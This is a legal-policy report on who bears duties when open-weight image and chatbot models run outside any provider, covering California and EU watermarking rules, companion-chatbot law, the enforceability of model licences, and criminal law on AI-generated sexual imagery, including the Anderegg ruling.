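The Act was due to start on 1 January 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 2 August. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes the version that took effect that month. It covered only providers whose systems had over 1 million monthly visitors or users. The civil penalty was $5,000 per violation, and each day of violation counted separately, so a provider that left an unmarked system online for 30 days could owe $150,000. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county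 counsel could sue. They could get an injunction and their legal fees against a licensee that kept using a system after its license was revoked.

That version lasted about eight weeks. On 30 September 2026 California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the new law removed the user threshold, so the Act now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. It also replaced the 96-hour revocation rule:

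- A provider must notify its licensees of their obligations under the Act.
- If it knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorization or send a notice of noncompliance.
- A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it and offering it to others, including any copies, and must report back.
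- If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must tell the attorney general.

The provider doesn't have to monitor or investigate its licensees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis of the bill, *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), lists no change to the $5,000 penalty.

These rules matter most when a licensee has a copy of the system. The provider of a hosted model can add the mark on its own servers, where customers can't tamper with the marking process. If a business customer removes marks afterwards, the provider knows who the customer is and can close the account well within 72 hours.

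Someone who downloads open weights can change the model itself, and the developer may not know who they are. The old threshold was also hard to apply to open weights because nobody can count the monthly users of a model that runs on private computers. SB 1000 solved that problem by removing the numerical threshold.

### A stripped model, reposted anonymously

Suppose a company releases an open-weight image model whose pictures all carry the required mark. Somebody downloads it, fine-tunes it until the mark disappears, and reposts it on a model-hosting site under a throwaway username. A third person downloads the altered version and makes pictures at home. All three are in California.

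| Party | SB 942 as it stood in August 2026 | Since SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | With over 1 million monthly users: require the mark by contract, and revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering its removal | At any size: notify licensees of their obligations; within 72 hours of knowing of a breach by an identifiable licensee, terminate or send notice |
| Person who stripped the mark | Stop using the model once the developer revokes the licence | Within 96 hours of notice, fix or withdraw the model and report back; probably also has a provider's duties |
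| Person running the altered copy at home | No duty to mark pictures | No duty to mark pictures |

When a journalist emails the developer a link to the repost, the developer learns that someone has altered its system, but it has a duty to act only if the licensee is identifiable. The developer has only a username. The hosting site may hold an email address, but the developer has no duty to ask for it. A court that read the requirement broadly could decide that a username is enough if the site lets the developer message the user. The developer would then have 72 hours to send a notice, and the user would have another 96 hours to respond. If the user didn't respond, the developer would report the username to the attorney general, who could try to make the hosting site disclose its information about the account.

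That is the most the licence process can produce, and on a stricter reading of "identifiable" it produces nothing. The August version was no better, because a developer could have revoked an unknown person's licence within 96 hours but the files would have stayed on that person's disk.

SB 1000 probably changed the legal position of the person who stripped the model. Someone who fine-tunes a model and posts the result has arguably "produced" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Before 30 September, a hobbyist with a few hundred downloads was far below the threshold. Now the hobbyist may be a provider who must mark every picture and offer the public a free tool for checking the marks. A court might find that small changes to somebody else's model don't amount to producing one. Either way, the amendment improved the wording but didn't make an anonymous person easier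 to find.

The provider's duty, as worded, doesn't cover the person at home, because a model on a private computer isn't publicly accessible and this person has never received a notice. Even if the developer's original licence still covers the altered copy, the developer has no way to learn that this person exists.

Another law may close part of this gap. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a bill "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark" among those signed on the same day as SB 1000. The short description doesn't specify whether the ban covers private individuals, or whether disabling a model's marking function counts as deleting a watermark. Model-hosting sites will have their own duties from January 2027.

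### Do built-in watermarks survive fine-tuning?

A developer can mark pictures in several ways, and the method determines how much of the marking is left after a user downloads the model. The simplest is to attach metadata to the picture file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry group behind the best-known metadata standard, acknowledges in its own explainer that metadata can be removed, as TechInformed notes. The software that runs the model can also add an invisible watermark to each finished picture, but a home user can skip that step. The third method is to train the model to include the watermark in every picture it makes, and only this method makes the marking part of the weights.

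The durability of marking built into a model's weights is disputed. Tse and colleagues state flatly that users can remove it by fine-tuning, by editing the weights directly, or by changing how the model runs. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, likewise argues that a duty to watermark is difficult to enforce for open models because users can often remove or bypass the watermark. Neither tested this experimentally.

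*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a review led by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the research on whether fine-tuning removes watermarks as mixed. One study it cites, *Stable signature is unstable* (Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested a well-known scheme that builds the watermark into the part of an image model that produces the final picture. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned that part until the watermark was gone, and the pictures still looked good. Other researchers are working on marks that are harder to remove, including some with mathematical guarantees. These guarantees normally cover only changes up to a certain size, and somebody with the weights can always make a bigger change.

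A skilled and determined person can probably remove most built-in watermarks today, though it is unclear how much work the best ones would take. As with safety training, once one person has done it, everyone else can download the result.

This makes it hard to apply SB 1000's requirement that the mark be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Few developers of open-weight models could honestly promise that. The Act requires a mark only to the extent technically feasible, so a developer could argue that a removable watermark is the best anyone can do. If that argument fails, the Act might in effect prohibit releasing some image models openly in California, which its drafters don't seem to have intended. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both bills, acknowledged in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis that some marking methods aren't yet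 robust. Compressing a file or adding noise to a picture can defeat them, even when nobody has modified the model.

A fragile watermark still has some value because many users won't bother to remove it. Mai and colleagues give the example of police who find a watermarked image on a seized computer. The watermark shows which model made the image, and if that model is also on the computer, this helps police tell whether the user created an illegal image or only downloaded it. The watermark can't lead police to the computer, but it can supply some of the evidence that a host's logs would have provided.

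### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 divides labelling duties between providers and deployers. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must ensure, as far as technically feasible, that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format" and detectable as artificial. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority. Deployers who make a deepfake (a realistic imitation of, for example, a real person or event) must disclose that it is artificial. There are exceptions, including a lighter duty for obviously artistic or satirical work.

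In a statement on the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the working group on marking for the EU's code of practice said that the EU's marking rules would apply from 2 August 2026 and were aligned with California's. In late 2025 the European Commission had proposed extra time for generators already on the market, so the rules may apply to them later. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

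The company that offers a hosted image generator is the provider and marks the pictures on its own servers. An advertising agency that uses the generator to make a realistic video of a politician is a deployer and has to label the video. If the agency doesn't, the provider's mark may still show where the video came from.

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The man making a fake nude of his colleague at home therefore has no duty under Article 50 to label it. He would have no such duty if he used a hosted service either, but the service would have had to mark the picture. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, not on where the computer is, so a freelance designer who makes deepfakes for clients on a home computer is a deployer with the full duty to disclose. If the designer ignores that duty,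 a regulator would have to notice the unlabelled video and trace it before enforcing the rule.

Whether anyone is the provider depends on what the person downloaded. If it was a finished app that runs an image model locally, the app's publisher is normally the provider and should build in the marking. This applies even if the app is free and open-source, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to those covered by Article 50.

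If the person instead downloaded bare weights from one place and a general-purpose program from another, it is much less clear that anybody provided an AI system. The weights alone are a model, which the Act treats as one component of a system. The program can run thousands of different models and generates nothing without one. The user combined them, but only for private use. De Gregorio argues that watermarking duties belong with whoever builds the system or application, because marking built into the model is so easy to remove. That is sensible when a company builds the application, but it places the duty on users when they assemble their own, and they are the people least likely to carry it out.

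The personal-use exemption covers only the duties of deployers, and the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. On a very literal reading, a hobbyist who builds an image generator at home and gives it a name could be a provider, with a duty to mark its pictures even if nobody else will see them. A regulator seems unlikely to pursue such a case.

Someone who strips the marking and reposts the model is a more serious problem. Under the Act, a person makes something available on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity", which can be free of charge. A company that gives away an unmarked model to attract customers probably meets that test. An anonymous hobbyist with nothing to sell may not, and the provider's duty would then not apply to them. California's new definition has no commercial test, so its wording is broader than Europe's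 on this point.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are AI systems that act as a friend, partner or confidant. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates the "operator", which it defines as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

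The *California Tech Legislation Roundup* from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, summarises the extra rules that apply when a chatbot operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours that it isn't human and suggest a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

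*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several further bills on chatbots and independent audits.

For a hosted companion, all of this is practical. The company has accounts, so it may know a user's age. It can time a session and check messages for signs of a crisis. If it fails, a family knows whom to sue, and the company's logs can show what the chatbot told their child.

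If a 15-year-old downloads an open-weight model and a character file and talks to the resulting chatbot every night on a gaming PC, nobody is making a platform available to anyone else. The teenager is both the user and the only person who could be the operator. SB 243 doesn't need an exemption for personal use, because its duties only make sense when one person supplies a chatbot to another. This gap in the wording is hard to repair, because extending the law to this case would make the teenager responsible for the reminders it requires, such as the one to take a break every three hours.

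The line is less clear when one person runs the model for others. If the teenager's older friend runs it at home and lets a dozen people talk to it through a group chat, the friend is making a chatbot available to users. The definition of an operator doesn't require a company, a fee or a large audience. The friend probably has the same duties as a commercial operator, including the procedure for suicidal users, but almost certainly doesn't know about them. The state is unlikely to find out unless something goes badly wrong, though an injured user would know whom to sue.

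The publisher of a companion app that downloads a model and then works offline could also be an operator. It could program the three-hour reminder into the app, but it couldn't read the conversations or verify the user's age. Its duties towards minors begin only when it knows that a user is a minor, so a publisher whose app never asks for the user's age may never have those duties. A user who finds the reminder annoying could switch to an open-source app and remove the reminder from its code.

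## Can the licence on downloadable weights replace terms of service?

A model licence can forbid the same uses as a host's terms of service. If courts enforced those restrictions, a developer could sue a user even though it has no account to close. California's SB 942 relied on licences in this way. Henderson and Lemley think most such restrictions would be hard to enforce in court. Their argument is strong for private users at home but weaker for companies the developer can identify.

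### What the licences forbid

More than half of the most popular open-weight models have licences that don't forbid any use. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 223 were under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT, two standard open-source licences. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy, and 75 had no explicit licence.

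The MIT licence, 166 words long by CEPA's count, lets people do almost anything with the software if they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 adds rules on patents and a duty to mark changed files. By design, neither limits what people use the software for. The Open Source Definition doesn't allow a licence to discriminate against a field of endeavour, so one that ruled out weapons research wouldn't count as open source. A man who uses an Apache-licensed model to make a fake nude of a colleague doesn't breach the licence, though he may be breaking the law.

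Some developers publish a use policy in addition to a permissive licence. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models, most of which are under Apache 2.0, but neither the licence nor the models' description pages mention it. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad, unconditional permission leaves no room for such a policy. That seems right, since Alibaba can hardly withdraw part of the permission on a web page that the user had no reason to visit.

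Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) incorporates the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaches the licence. Meta can then terminate the licence, and the user must delete the model and stop using it. Among other things, the policy forbids using Llama with other tools designed to generate unlawful content.

A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) combines open-source permissions with a list of forbidden uses, usually about 13 of them in an annex. Early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion had this kind of licence.

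| Licence | Forbidden uses | Duties when passing the model on |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Include the licence, keep existing notices, mark changed files |
| Llama 4 | Everything in Meta's acceptable use policy | Include the agreement and a notice, display "Built with Llama", start a derived model's name with "Llama" |
| RAIL (early Stable Diffusion) | A list that includes harassment, defamation and medical advice | Bind the next user to the same restrictions |

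Acceptable use policies vary a good deal in what they prohibit. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models, and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six policies expressly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, 21 mentioned harm to children or CSAM, and seven mentioned weapons.

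Developers also edit the lists of use restrictions they borrow. According to CEPA, DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model left out a common restriction on using AI in justice, law enforcement and immigration. Tencent added a ban on uses that disrespect the "social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions". Any dispute over those terms would go to a Chinese court.

### Do developers own the weights?

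An open-source licence is enforceable mainly through copyright. Copying somebody's software without permission is infringement, and the licence gives permission on certain conditions. Someone who ignores the conditions is copying without permission, so the owner can sue. The owner doesn't have to prove that this person agreed to the licence, because copyright binds everyone.

A developer can't enforce the licence through copyright law if it has no copyright in the weights. Henderson and Lemley think it probably has none, because US copyright law requires a human author. People choose the training data and method, but an automated process sets the billions of weights, and nobody decides that a particular one should be 0.1 and not 1.2. The US Copyright Office generally refuses to register pictures that a machine made from a prompt, because it regards the prompt as something like instructions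 to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think that training a model gives people no more control over the individual weights than prompting gives them over a picture.

Their second reason is that weights are in effect a long set of instructions for turning an input into an output, and copyright doesn't protect a procedure, process or method of operation, however it's written down.

US courts have protected compiled computer programs since the 1980s, and a developer could point out that these, like weights, are unreadable strings of numbers. But a compiled program is translated from code that a person wrote, and weights have no human-written original.

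Developers have little else to license. Most disclaim any rights in a model's outputs or assign those rights to the user. They have mostly scraped the training data from other people's websites, and the United States has no separate right in databases. The program that runs the model is probably protected, but users can usually run the same weights with different software. A developer could also argue that its weights contain stored copies of works it owns, but that argument would be awkward to make in court while authors and publishers are suing AI companies on the theory that models store copies of the plaintiffs' works.

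All this is a prediction. As Chae and colleagues point out, there is no settled precedent on whether copyright covers weights.

### What a contract claim would need

Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract, and so must show that the user agreed to the terms. American courts generally enforce "clickwrap" agreements, in which the user clicks a button to accept, but they are much less willing to enforce terms that a website merely links to.

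Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official source has to click to accept the licence. But people regularly re-upload open-weight models with the licence altered or missing, and many copies are on sites that don't require users to agree to any terms. Meta treats anyone who uses Llama as having accepted the licence, but a court is unlikely to apply that to someone who never saw it.

A contract also binds only the people who made it. If one user accepts the licence and passes the model to a friend, the developer may have a claim against the first user but normally has none against the friend. Courts have occasionally enforced terms attached to a particular object or piece of software against whoever ends up with it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this could work for a chatbot's answers, which have no terms attached. Weights packaged with a licence file are closer to those cases, but only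 if everyone who re-uploads the model includes the file.

Even a valid contract may be unenforceable because of preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Most courts apply section 301 even to material that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts. Otherwise a company could use its terms to recreate the ownership that Congress decided not to give it.

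Courts disagree about how far such licences can be enforced. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence, packaged with the software, that prohibited commercial use of a database of phone listings. The court reasoned that a simple two-party contract isn't equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it.

The Second Circuit took a different view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that the Copyright Act displaced Genius's contract claim. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, rejected a similar claim by X (formerly Twitter) against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. Alsup wrote that X was trying to entrench "its own private copyright system".

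Bans on harmful uses are more likely to hold up than bans on copying. A ban on impersonation protects people's privacy more than it controls copying, and Alsup accepted that privacy laws would survive. Henderson and Lemley think a narrow, specific ban of this kind might hold up against someone who actually agreed to it. They are far more sceptical of terms that forbid distillation.

A developer that sued for breach of the licence and won might still recover little. Contract damages compensate the developer for its own losses, and it loses very little when a user makes a fake nude of a colleague. The colleague suffers the harm, but she isn't a party to the licence and probably couldn't sue under it.

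The Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on breaking digital locks doesn't help, because open weights have none. Another part of the Act lets copyright owners ask websites to take down infringing copies, and in 2023 Meta sent such requests over unofficial copies of its first Llama model. Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests.

As of their 2025 article, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sought damages or an injunction in court under terms like these. Developers had obvious chances to do so, since nearly all the open image models have terms that would cover non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and many people were using the models to make it. Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139 was about unauthorized access, so it isn't really an exception.

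Some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world, so the cost of a lawsuit doesn't explain this. Henderson and Lemley suggest that self-interest may. AI companies collect training data from websites whose terms often forbid it. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce online terms strictly would give those websites a precedent to use against AI companies, and a developer that lost might weaken everyone's terms, including its own.

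### When would a licence hold up?

The best precedent for developers is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a project that made free software for controlling model trains. A company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and other notices that the licence required. The Federal Circuit held that those requirements were conditions of the permission to copy, so a company that ignored them could be infringing copyright, not just breaking a promise. This let Jacobsen seek copyright's stronger remedies.

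If a court decides that weights are copyrightable, *Jacobsen* would help a developer act against someone who strips out the licence and reposts the model, but it would help less against someone who uses the model in forbidden ways. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term is infringement only when the breach involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Playing World of Warcraft with bots broke the game's terms but didn't infringe its copyright.

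A ban on making fake nudes looks much more like a ban on bots than like a duty to credit the authors. So even if copyright protects the weights, many use restrictions might only be contractual promises. A developer might get round this by first terminating the licence, which would make any later copying unlicensed, but it would need to know whose licence to terminate.

Contract claims are most promising against known businesses. Suppose a start-up clicks to accept the Llama licence, builds the model into a product, and lets its customers use the product for something Meta forbids. There is a record of the click, and the start-up has a registered address and perhaps some money to pay a judgment. Meta might find the breach by searching the web for "Built with Llama", which the licence requires the start-up to display.

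The start-up could still argue preemption. Meta's licence sends all disputes to the courts of California, a reasonable place to make that argument because Alsup made his ruling there and the federal appeals court's position is unclear. But few start-ups would want to pay for that test case. Henderson and Lemley accept that business users may obey a doubtful term simply to avoid a lawsuit.

A licence also has more force when a company hosts the model and requires its customers to comply with the licence. Databricks, which runs models for business customers, lists the licence and use policy for each model and makes customers responsible for complying with them. The restriction is then part of an ordinary commercial relationship with a company that can refuse further service. This doesn't help when users run the model themselves, because no host is involved.

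### European differences

European law would probably reach a similar result on copyright, because it also requires an author's own intellectual creation. The EU has a separate database right for people who invest substantially in collecting or checking the contents of a database, but it probably doesn't cover weights. It protects collections of independent items that a user can look up one by one, and a single weight means nothing by itself.

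The EU has no general equivalent of section 301, which could matter for contract claims. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had accepted Ryanair's terms and then copied its flight data. The EU's Court of Justice held that when neither copyright nor the database right protects the data, EU database law doesn't stop the owner from restricting its use by contract, though national law might. A court in Amsterdam could therefore reject an objection that would defeat a developer's claim in New York.

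A developer would still have to show that the user agreed to the licence. If the user is a European consumer, a national court can refuse to enforce an unfair standard term against them. A company also generally has to sue European consumers in their home country, whatever the contract provides, so the clause in Meta's licence that sends disputes to California courts probably wouldn't bind a hobbyist in Lyon.

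Under the Llama 4 licence, Meta grants people and companies based in the EU no rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, except as end users of somebody else's product. If the hobbyist in Lyon downloads one from a mirror, Meta's natural complaint is that the hobbyist copied it without permission, but that is a copyright claim, which fails if weights aren't copyrightable.

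### The Chinese military's reported use of Llama

In the best-known apparent breach of an open-weight licence, researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army built a military chatbot on an early Llama model, Reuters reported in November 2024. Meta's policy, as quoted by TechRadar, banned the use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the episode as showing that developers often have limited ability to enforce their licences.

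The case is reasonable evidence for that, though it is only one case and the use remains an allegation. It also shows how much a developer depends on luck to learn of a breach. The researchers had described the chatbot in a paper, and if they hadn't, Meta would have had no logs from which to discover the use. Once Meta knew, it could sue institutions connected to a foreign army or complain publicly, but neither would have removed the model from their computers.

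Within days, Meta announced it would offer Llama to US government agencies and their contractors for national security work. According to TechRadar, the partners included Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons. There may be good reasons to treat the two armies differently. But Meta had written the ban and could decide alone who was exempt, which is a poor basis for a rule about the military use of AI.

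### One model in three hands

Suppose a company releases an image model under a licence like Llama's, with a ban on sexual images of real people. A hobbyist clicks to accept the licence, fine-tunes the model to make fake nudes, and posts the result without the licence on a hosting site, under a made-up name. Somebody else copies the files to a mirror site. A man who wants a fake nude of his colleague then downloads them from the mirror without having to accept any terms.

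| | Claim in contract | Claim in copyright, if weights are protected | How the developer would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None for misuse by others; the licence disclaims liability to users | None for releasing its own model | Not applicable |
| Hobbyist who uploads the altered copy | Yes, for breaking the use policy and omitting the licence | Yes, for distributing the model without the required notices | By searching hosting sites, or from a tip |
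| Man who downloads it from the mirror | Almost certainly none | Yes, for copying without permission | Only if the picture surfaces and someone traces both him and the model |

The company has a decent case against the hobbyist, who clicked to accept the licence and then broke several of its terms at once. It first has to find out who the hobbyist is, probably by getting a court to order the hosting site to hand over account records. It can then terminate the licence and demand that the hobbyist delete the model. If it gets a court order, the hobbyist has to take the post down, but the copy on the mirror will remain.

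For the man at home, the outcome depends on whether copyright protects the weights. If it doesn't, the company has no real claim against him under its licence, because he never agreed to it, and he is free to use the files as far as the company is concerned. If it does, he infringed copyright when he downloaded them, even if he didn't know a licence existed.

In that case, the company would have trouble finding the hobbyist. Meta asks the public to report violations of its policy, but nobody can report a picture that has never left his computer. If the picture does get out, it doesn't normally come with a record of the model that made it, particularly if his version adds no watermark. The company is most likely to hear about him if the police search his computer for some other reason, and its licence hardly matters by then.

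The disclaimer in the licence protects the company only from people who accepted it, and the colleague never did. To sue the company for releasing the model, she would need a claim from another area of law, such as negligence.

If the company had used Apache 2.0, it would have even less recourse, because the licence would have allowed the hobbyist to post the altered model as long as they included the licence text and marked the changes.

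### Norms, removal and public law

Chae and colleagues, who favour use restrictions, concede that developers will struggle to detect breaches and sue over them, but think a use policy can still set shared expectations. They suggest that download pages require people to acknowledge safety information, and that users report obvious violations. Hosting sites could then remove or restrict models with a record of misuse, and a breached licence gives a site a simple reason to do so.

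They also propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models, with a use policy attached and permissions that cover more than copyright. That would end the conflict between Apache's unconditional permission and policies like Alibaba's, but it wouldn't create an agreement with someone who downloads the weights from a mirror.

Some evidence suggests that people take terms seriously even when a court might not. Henderson and Lemley cite research finding that people feel obliged to keep contracts the law wouldn't enforce. They also mention a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained a model on ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI's terms forbid. But norms mostly influence people who care what others in their field think, so they are less likely to restrain someone who makes fake nudes of a colleague than a researcher with scruples about training data.

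A badly drafted licence can deter the wrong people. Llama 3.2's policy forbids users from intentionally removing the model's safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. A university team that wants to test how easily those measures come off may decide not to risk breaking the licence, while someone who wants an unrestricted model will remove them anyway. Henderson and Lemley also worry that policymakers will see a long list of prohibited uses and assume that somebody is enforcing it.

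They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are unlawful. Legislation at least goes through a political process, whereas a company writes its terms alone and enforces them when that suits its business, which may mean going after competitors before abusers. They acknowledge that relying on legislation has a drawback, because the First Amendment prevents American governments from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a private contract could in principle forbid. They think it probably doesn't protect CSAM and NCII, so it is much less of an obstacle to banning those.

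In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open-weight models to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The suit relied on California's unfair competition law, so the city didn't need to prove that the operators had accepted any developer's licence. The defendants were businesses with public websites. Someone running a model from a mirror site on their own computer is harder to find, but a criminal statute applies to them whether or not they accepted a licence.

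## How does criminal law work when no provider is involved?

A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague on his own computer has no host whose terms he could break, and the developer of the model probably can't enforce its licence against him. In England and Wales, he still commits a crime by making the picture, even if he never shows it to anyone. Under US federal law, he generally commits a crime only if he publishes it, although some states also punish making one.

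AI-generated sexual imagery is the clearest test of criminal law without a provider, because the main offences apply to the user and don't depend on accounts or services. Mai and colleagues sort the law into five acts: creating content, possessing it, distributing it, creating or providing tools, and providing instructions. They compare England and Wales, which share one criminal law, with the United States. Fake NCII has to show a real, identifiable adult, whereas some definitions of CSAM include images of children who don't exist. In late 2026 the position was roughly this:

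| Act | CSAM: England and Wales | CSAM: United States | Adult NCII: England and Wales | Adult NCII: United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating | Offence | Federal offence if the image is obscene or shows an identifiable child; most states have their own laws | Offence since February 2026 | No federal offence; some states have one |
| Possessing | Offence | Federal offence, but the Constitution protects some possession at home | No general offence | No federal offence |
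| Distributing | Offence | Federal offence; most states have their own laws | Offence since January 2024 | Federal offence since May 2025 |
| Making or supplying tools | Offence in a 2026 Act, not in force in late August | No federal offence; bans in Texas and Tennessee | Offence since June 2026 | No federal offence; bans in Texas and Minnesota |
| Supplying instructions | Possessing a manual is an offence; extension to AI images not in force in late August | No specific offence | No specific offence | No specific offence |

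### Making, keeping and sharing an image

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make or distribute an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A pseudo-photograph is any image that appears to be a photograph, so the Act covers realistic AI images. The Youth Justice Legal Centre notes that the method of creation is irrelevant. Possessing such an image is a separate offence under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers possession of non-photographic images of children, such as cartoons and drawings, if they are pornographic and also grossly offensive, disgusting or obscene.

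English courts treat downloading an image as "making" it. Someone who generated an image and someone who downloaded it can therefore face the same charge, although creating a new image normally brings a longer sentence.

The offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking somebody else to create one, came into force on 6 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. According to the solicitor Helen Holder, the image must appear to be a photograph or film of the person and to show them as an adult in an intimate state. A person who creates such an image is guilty if they did so intentionally, without the consent of the person shown and without reasonably believing that person consented. Bailie (2026) notes in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly, that only a magistrates'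 court can try the offence, so Parliament has treated it as relatively minor.

Sharing such an image, or threatening to, has been an offence since 31 January 2024, according to the College of Policing's *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state*. Mai and colleagues identify no offence of merely possessing one. In South Korea, however, possessing or watching a sexually explicit deepfake is punishable by up to three years in prison, Bailie reports.

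In the United States, the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) covers publishing intimate images online but not making or keeping them. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and the maximum sentence is two years. The Act covers images of children only if the child is identifiable. Its rules on removal by platforms don't affect an image that never leaves a private computer.

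English law also punishes people for possessing instructions. Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to possess an item containing "advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". In March 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery online, discovered a guide to making such images with a mainstream AI model. But according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the 2015 definition excluded pseudo-photographs, so it probably didn't cover a guide to making AI images. Section 75 of the 2026 Act extends the offence to such guides. Mai and colleagues describe these guides as already illegal, which seems right only once section 75 is in force.

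They found no equivalent offence in the United States. An American who coaches a particular offender could still be guilty of aiding and abetting.

### Private possession and the US Constitution

The First Amendment makes it harder for American governments to punish people for what they keep at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state couldn't punish a man merely for having obscene films in his home. The Court made an exception for sexual images of real children in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), partly because punishing possession reduces demand for the abuse that produces them.

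In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court considered images that only appear to show children. It rejected the government's arguments that such images might encourage abusers and would make it harder to prosecute people who had images of real victims. As Mai and colleagues summarise the result, wholly synthetic imagery is protected speech unless it is obscene or shows an actual, identifiable child.

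Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene depictions of child abuse, section 1466A of title 18. American courts decide whether something is obscene with a three-part test from *Miller v. California* (1973):

- whether an average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex;
- whether it is patently offensive;
- whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

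The First Amendment does not protect distributing obscene material, but *Stanley* protects a person who keeps it at home. The decisions above left open whether *Stanley* still applies when an obscene image shows no real child. That question mattered little until AI could produce realistic images in bulk.

*United States v. Anderegg* raised the question of how criminal law applies when no provider is involved. Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man arrested in 2024, allegedly used the open-weight model Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic sexual images of young children. The Independent reported that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them abuse imagery. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with sending such material to a minor.

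In 2025 District Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed. The Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 25 August 2026, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) explains that the court held section 1466A's ban on possession unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg because the Supreme Court had already rejected every justification the government offered.

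All three judges agreed on the result. According to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026), one wrote separately that courts would benefit from more Supreme Court guidance, given how far technology has advanced. In mid-November, Gullon-Scott (2026) still treated the ruling as current law in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*. He argues that it has no real counterpart in the United Kingdom, where no constitutional right stops Parliament from banning private possession.

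The decision is narrower than some headlines suggested. It binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The advocacy group PACT stresses in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026) that it concerns possession at home of images that don't depict a particular child. It would not cover a picture based on a photograph of a real child. The Daily Wire reported that the other three charges remain pending. Producing obscene images under section 1466A carries five to 20 years in prison, while possession carries up to ten, so Anderegg still faces the more serious charges.

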